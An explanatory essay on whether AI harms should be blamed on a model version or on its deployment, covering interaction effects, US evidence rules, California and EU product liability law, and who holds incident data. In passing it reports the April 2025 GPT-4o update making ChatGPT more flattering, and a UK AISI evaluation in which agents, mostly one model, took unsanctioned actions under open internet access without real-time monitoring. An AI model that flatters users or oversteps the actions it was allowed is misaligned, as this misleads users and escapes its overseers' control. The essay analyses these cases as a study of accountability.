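People tend to blame whatever changed last. If the company had run the old model without the safeguard and then switched to the new model, incidents would have jumped after the switch, and most people would blame the model. If it had run the new model with the safeguard and then turned the safeguard off to save money, they would blame that decision. Both histories end with the same product and the same 20 incidents per million. A study of version changes looks only for the first kind of history, so it will tend to make the model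 look like the main cause.

### Why blame does not divide into percentages

Replacing the new model would prevent 19 of every 20 incidents, or 95%. Restoring the safeguard would also prevent 95%. The two figures add up to 190% because both include the same 19 incidents.

When the causes are added one at a time, the number of incidents attributed to each depends on the order. If an analyst starts with the old model and the safeguard on, switching to the new model adds no incidents, and then turning the safeguard off adds 19. In the reverse order, switching the model adds all 19. The analyst can average the two orders, which attributes half the incidents to each cause. This average is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result.

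But that half depends on how the analyst counts the causes. Suppose the safeguard consisted of a filter and a human reviewer, either of which would have caught the harmful answers. Three things then had to go wrong, and the model gets a third of the blame under the same method, although the incidents are the same.

A more useful calculation takes the effect of both changes together and subtracts the effect of each one alone:

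$$(20-1) - (1-1) - (1-1) = 19$$

The whole excess comes from the combination of the model and other factors, so we can't attribute a separate share of it to the model.

Hoffmann's categories of causes overlap because several mechanisms can contribute to one incident. The 89 AI failures in her sample of 200 incidents therefore don't mean that AI systems deserve 44.5% of the blame.

The effect of a model can also change from one deployment to another. If a share $p$ of conversations takes place without the safeguard, the new model multiplies the overall incident rate by

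$$RR = 1 + 19p$$

A company that always uses the safeguard would find a ratio of 1 and might tell its customers that the new model is as safe as the old one. A customer who then used the new model without the safeguard would have 20 times as many incidents as with the old model. A company whose safeguard was missing from 10% of conversations would find a ratio of 2.9, which is too high for its protected users and too low for its unprotected ones.

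### The organisation behind the model

The *sociotechnical* view is that harm comes from people, procedures and technology acting together, so a defect in the model is only part of an explanation. People chose the training data and the rewards, decided which tests the model had to pass, and released it to users.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 supports this view. OpenAI later said that launching it despite some testers' doubts had been "the wrong call". The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had not treated personality problems as a reason to block one. Comparing the April version with its predecessor can show that the new weights made ChatGPT more flattering, but not why OpenAI had no rule that would have stopped the release, because the same rules applied to both versions.

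Comparing model versions cannot reveal causes that stay the same across them, such as commercial pressure or a missing test. These causes may produce another faulty model after the company has withdrawn the first.

The UK AI Security Institute's incident had a similar background. AISI acknowledged that its own design choices and configurations had enabled the agents' behaviour "to some degree". It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not built real-time monitoring for this evaluation. As in the two-by-two example, an arrangement that had seemed safe with older models became dangerous with a newer one. Whoever introduces a new model has to check whether the existing safeguards are still enough.

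Some harms don't require a faulty model. Hoffmann calls one kind "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where people use it. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, in 2016. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. Another detector that sent out as many officers would cause the same delays. A version comparison would therefore find no model effect, but that wouldn't mean the system was harmless.

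In other cases, a comparison would show a large model effect but miss other important causes. A testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had taken English tests on behalf of immigrants to the UK. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas based on those decisions. Better software would have prevented most of this, but so would reviewers who questioned such a high rate of suspected cheating.

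Hoffmann also points out that a model often lacks the context to recognise malicious intent. A restriction that stops it from writing phishing emails will probably stop it from writing some legitimate ones. Someone who knows who the users are and what they need may be able to prevent the harm while blocking less legitimate use.

### What a deployer cannot repair

The main reply to the sociotechnical view is that most deployers don't control the model's weights. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot can add instructions, filter the answers, or stop using the product, but it can't retrain the model. It may not learn about a defect until a patient has been harmed. Telling the hospital that safety depends on the whole system could leave it responsible for a fault that only its supplier can fix.

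Safeguards also fail. Suppose 1,000 products use the new model from the example, and each one's safeguard is down 2% of the time, so about 20 products are unprotected at any moment. Repairing a safeguard helps only the product it belongs to, but retraining the model helps all 1,000, including those whose owners don't know they have a problem.

The AISI incident also supports this reply. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and some other models never attacked when the institute replayed the situation. If another model behaved safely in the same deployment, "the deployment allowed it" is an incomplete explanation, and the developer can't claim that any model would have done the same.

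Both sides are right about causation, so responsibility depends on what each party knew and could have done. A model effect shows that whoever controlled the weights had a way to prevent the harm. It doesn't clear the deployer, which has less excuse once it learns that the old model was safer. For example, a hospital that hears of the problem on Monday and could switch back to the old model in an hour has little excuse for incidents that happen on Friday.

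If one company both trains the model and runs the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the distinction matters less for deciding who should pay, but it still matters for deciding what the company should fix.

### Later fixes in American courts

US federal courts restrict the use of a rollback as evidence that the new model was defective, even though it looks like an admission. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 covers measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. A plaintiff can't use them to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

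The committee notes to *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2010) explain that a repair is not really an admission of fault, since people also make improvements after mere accidents. The more important reason, according to the notes, is that courts should not discourage people from making things safer. A company might hesitate to roll back a model while users were still at risk if doing so could make it lose in court.

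The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI began rolling back the April update on 28 April 2025, so the rule would stop someone harmed by the update on 26 April from using the rollback to prove a defect. It would not apply to someone harmed in June, though a judge could still exclude the rollback if the risk of prejudice or confusion substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

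The rule has exceptions. A plaintiff may use a later fix to challenge a witness's credibility. If the defendant disputes the point, the plaintiff may also use it to show that a precaution was feasible or that the defendant had control. In a 1961 case over a plane crash, an appeals court allowed evidence of Boeing's later design changes because they showed that a different design was possible. If a chatbot company claimed it could not have made its model less flattering, a plaintiff could likewise offer the rollback as evidence, but the company could probably keep it out by conceding that a less flattering model was feasible. The exception for control could matter when a deployer says it had no say over which model it used, since its later switch to another model may show that it did.

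Replaying an old conversation on another model falls outside the wording of the rule because it does not change the product. A count of incidents before and after a rollback is less clearly outside the rule, because jurors could hardly hear the count without learning of the rollback.

State courts have their own rules. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the Supreme Court of California considered a 1964 accident in which a vehicle called the Scout plunged into a canyon. The plaintiff blamed its aluminium gear box, which the manufacturer switched to iron in 1967. The court held that California's ban on evidence of such later changes did not apply to *strict liability*, under which a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The court thought it unrealistic to expect a mass producer to put off improvements, and risk many more lawsuits,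 just to keep evidence of them from a jury.

The dissenting judge, William Clark, objected that manufacturers change products for many reasons, including cost and sales, and that car makers make hundreds of changes for each new model. Jurors who hear about only one change may give it too much weight. AI releases that bundle several changes raise the same problem. Not every state follows California. A committee comment on the Minnesota Legislature's website records a decision rejecting *Ault*.

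The court in *Ault* also let experts describe two other Scout accidents, largely because all three gear boxes were made of the same aluminium and were said to have similar defects. A plaintiff in an AI case might likewise argue that evidence of other incidents should be admitted because they involved the same model version. The defendant could reply that the system prompt or the filters were different.

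These rules may soon matter for GPT-4o. On 3 February 2026, a California Superior Court judge ordered the coordination of lawsuits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). At least one complaint relies on a version change. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a family's claim that ChatGPT caused a 23-year-old man's mental illness and suicide "after its upgrade to GPT-4o". Because that upgrade came before the injury, the limits on later fixes would not prevent a comparison with the previous model.

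Two other cases, one over a man's killing of his mother and the other over his suicide, could put overlapping facts before different courts. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt the suicide case while the state case over the killing continued, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both suits claim strict liability and negligence. A later change to ChatGPT might therefore be admissible in the state court, but not in the federal one, to prove a defect.

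The coordination order and the April ruling were procedural and did not decide whether any version was defective. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the company's responsibility as unresolved.

Even a well-established model effect may not decide an individual case. US civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's product more likely than not caused the injury. If the new model multiplies the rate by $RR$ and does so only by adding incidents, the share of its incidents that would not have happened under the old model is

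$$\frac{RR-1}{RR}$$

In the earlier chatbot example, the ratio of 1.8 alone gives a 44% probability that a particular user's injury was due to the new model. The ratio would have to be above 2 for that to be more likely than not. Evidence from the user's own conversation can raise or lower the probability. For example, it would be lower if replays showed that the old model would have given the same answer.

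### The European directive

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so the new one does not cover GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February.

The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not the loss of data used for professional purposes. A business that lost its customer database to a coding agent would need another legal basis for its claim.

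A European court cannot find a product defective solely because a better version exists or appears later, so releasing a safer model doesn't prove that the old one was defective. The court must consider recalls and other safety interventions, including the company's own, but these don't create a presumption of a defect. Rolling back a model for safety reasons would probably count as such an intervention. A US federal court might exclude evidence of these interventions.

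Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect came from an update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company whose chatbot was safe at launch would therefore still be liable if it installed a harmful model two years later.

Some updates are a *substantial modification*, and the directive treats the product as newly available from the date of that modification. Unless other safety rules set their own threshold, to qualify, an update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, alter the existing one or increase the risk. A version comparison could help to prove an increase in risk, but the new model in the two-by-two example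 increases it only when the safeguard is off, so lawyers could disagree about which column to use.

The directive also covers harm with several causes. Suppose a start-up builds a health chatbot on another company's model and leaves out a safeguard. If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim full compensation from either one, so the court can award it without first deciding each company's share of the blame. The companies can argue afterwards about how to split the cost.

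The model's developer can escape liability by proving that the defect is due to the chatbot's design or the start-up's instructions. In the example, the developer would point out that its new model caused only 1 incident per million with the safeguard on. The start-up would answer that with the old model, its product had been just as safe without the safeguard.

### Who holds the evidence

Companies hold nearly all the data needed to settle such arguments, and they can choose what to publish. All four of these comparisons come from the two-by-two table:

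| Comparison | Incidents per million | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new model, safeguard on | 1 and 1 | The new model is harmless |
| Old and new model, safeguard off | 1 and 20 | The new model is to blame |
| Safeguard on and off, old model | 1 and 1 | The safeguard is unnecessary |
| Safeguard on and off, new model | 1 and 20 | The missing safeguard is to blame |

A company could clear either the model or the deployment without publishing a single false number. Outsiders should therefore ask for all four rates.

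Each explanation can be convenient for the company. Blaming a model it has already retired makes the problem look solved and draws attention away from the decision to release that model. Blaming a prompt protects the reputation of a model the company still wants to sell. xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts had this advantage because it cleared the model around the launch of Grok 4. Blaming the user can reduce what a company owes. Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI told a California court that a teenager's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. Under the EU directive, a victim's fault can reduce compensation, but courts must take into account misuse that a company could reasonably have foreseen.

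An explanation that embarrasses an organization deserves more trust than a convenient one, because the organization had less reason to invent it, though the convenient one may still be true. Two examples are AISI's criticism of its own test design and OpenAI's admission that it should not have launched the April update. AISI also said it planned an independent review by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Outside reviewers can do more if they have access to the retired model and the logs as well as the company's account.

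Lawsuits can force companies to look for evidence. Hoffmann describes software that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. It made errors for more than 19% of them. People complained repeatedly, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit made them inspect the software.

Under the EU directive, a court can similarly order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once claimants have shown that their claim is plausible. This can include new documents that the company compiles from its records, such as a table of incidents by model version. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm,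 is likely.

These powers work only if the records exist. A company that never logged which model answered each request has no such record to disclose, and one that runs no replays avoids creating evidence against itself. The directive partly addresses this by presuming a defect when a product lacks logging that safety law requires. Where no law requires a company to log model versions, keeping poor records may still be legally safer for it.
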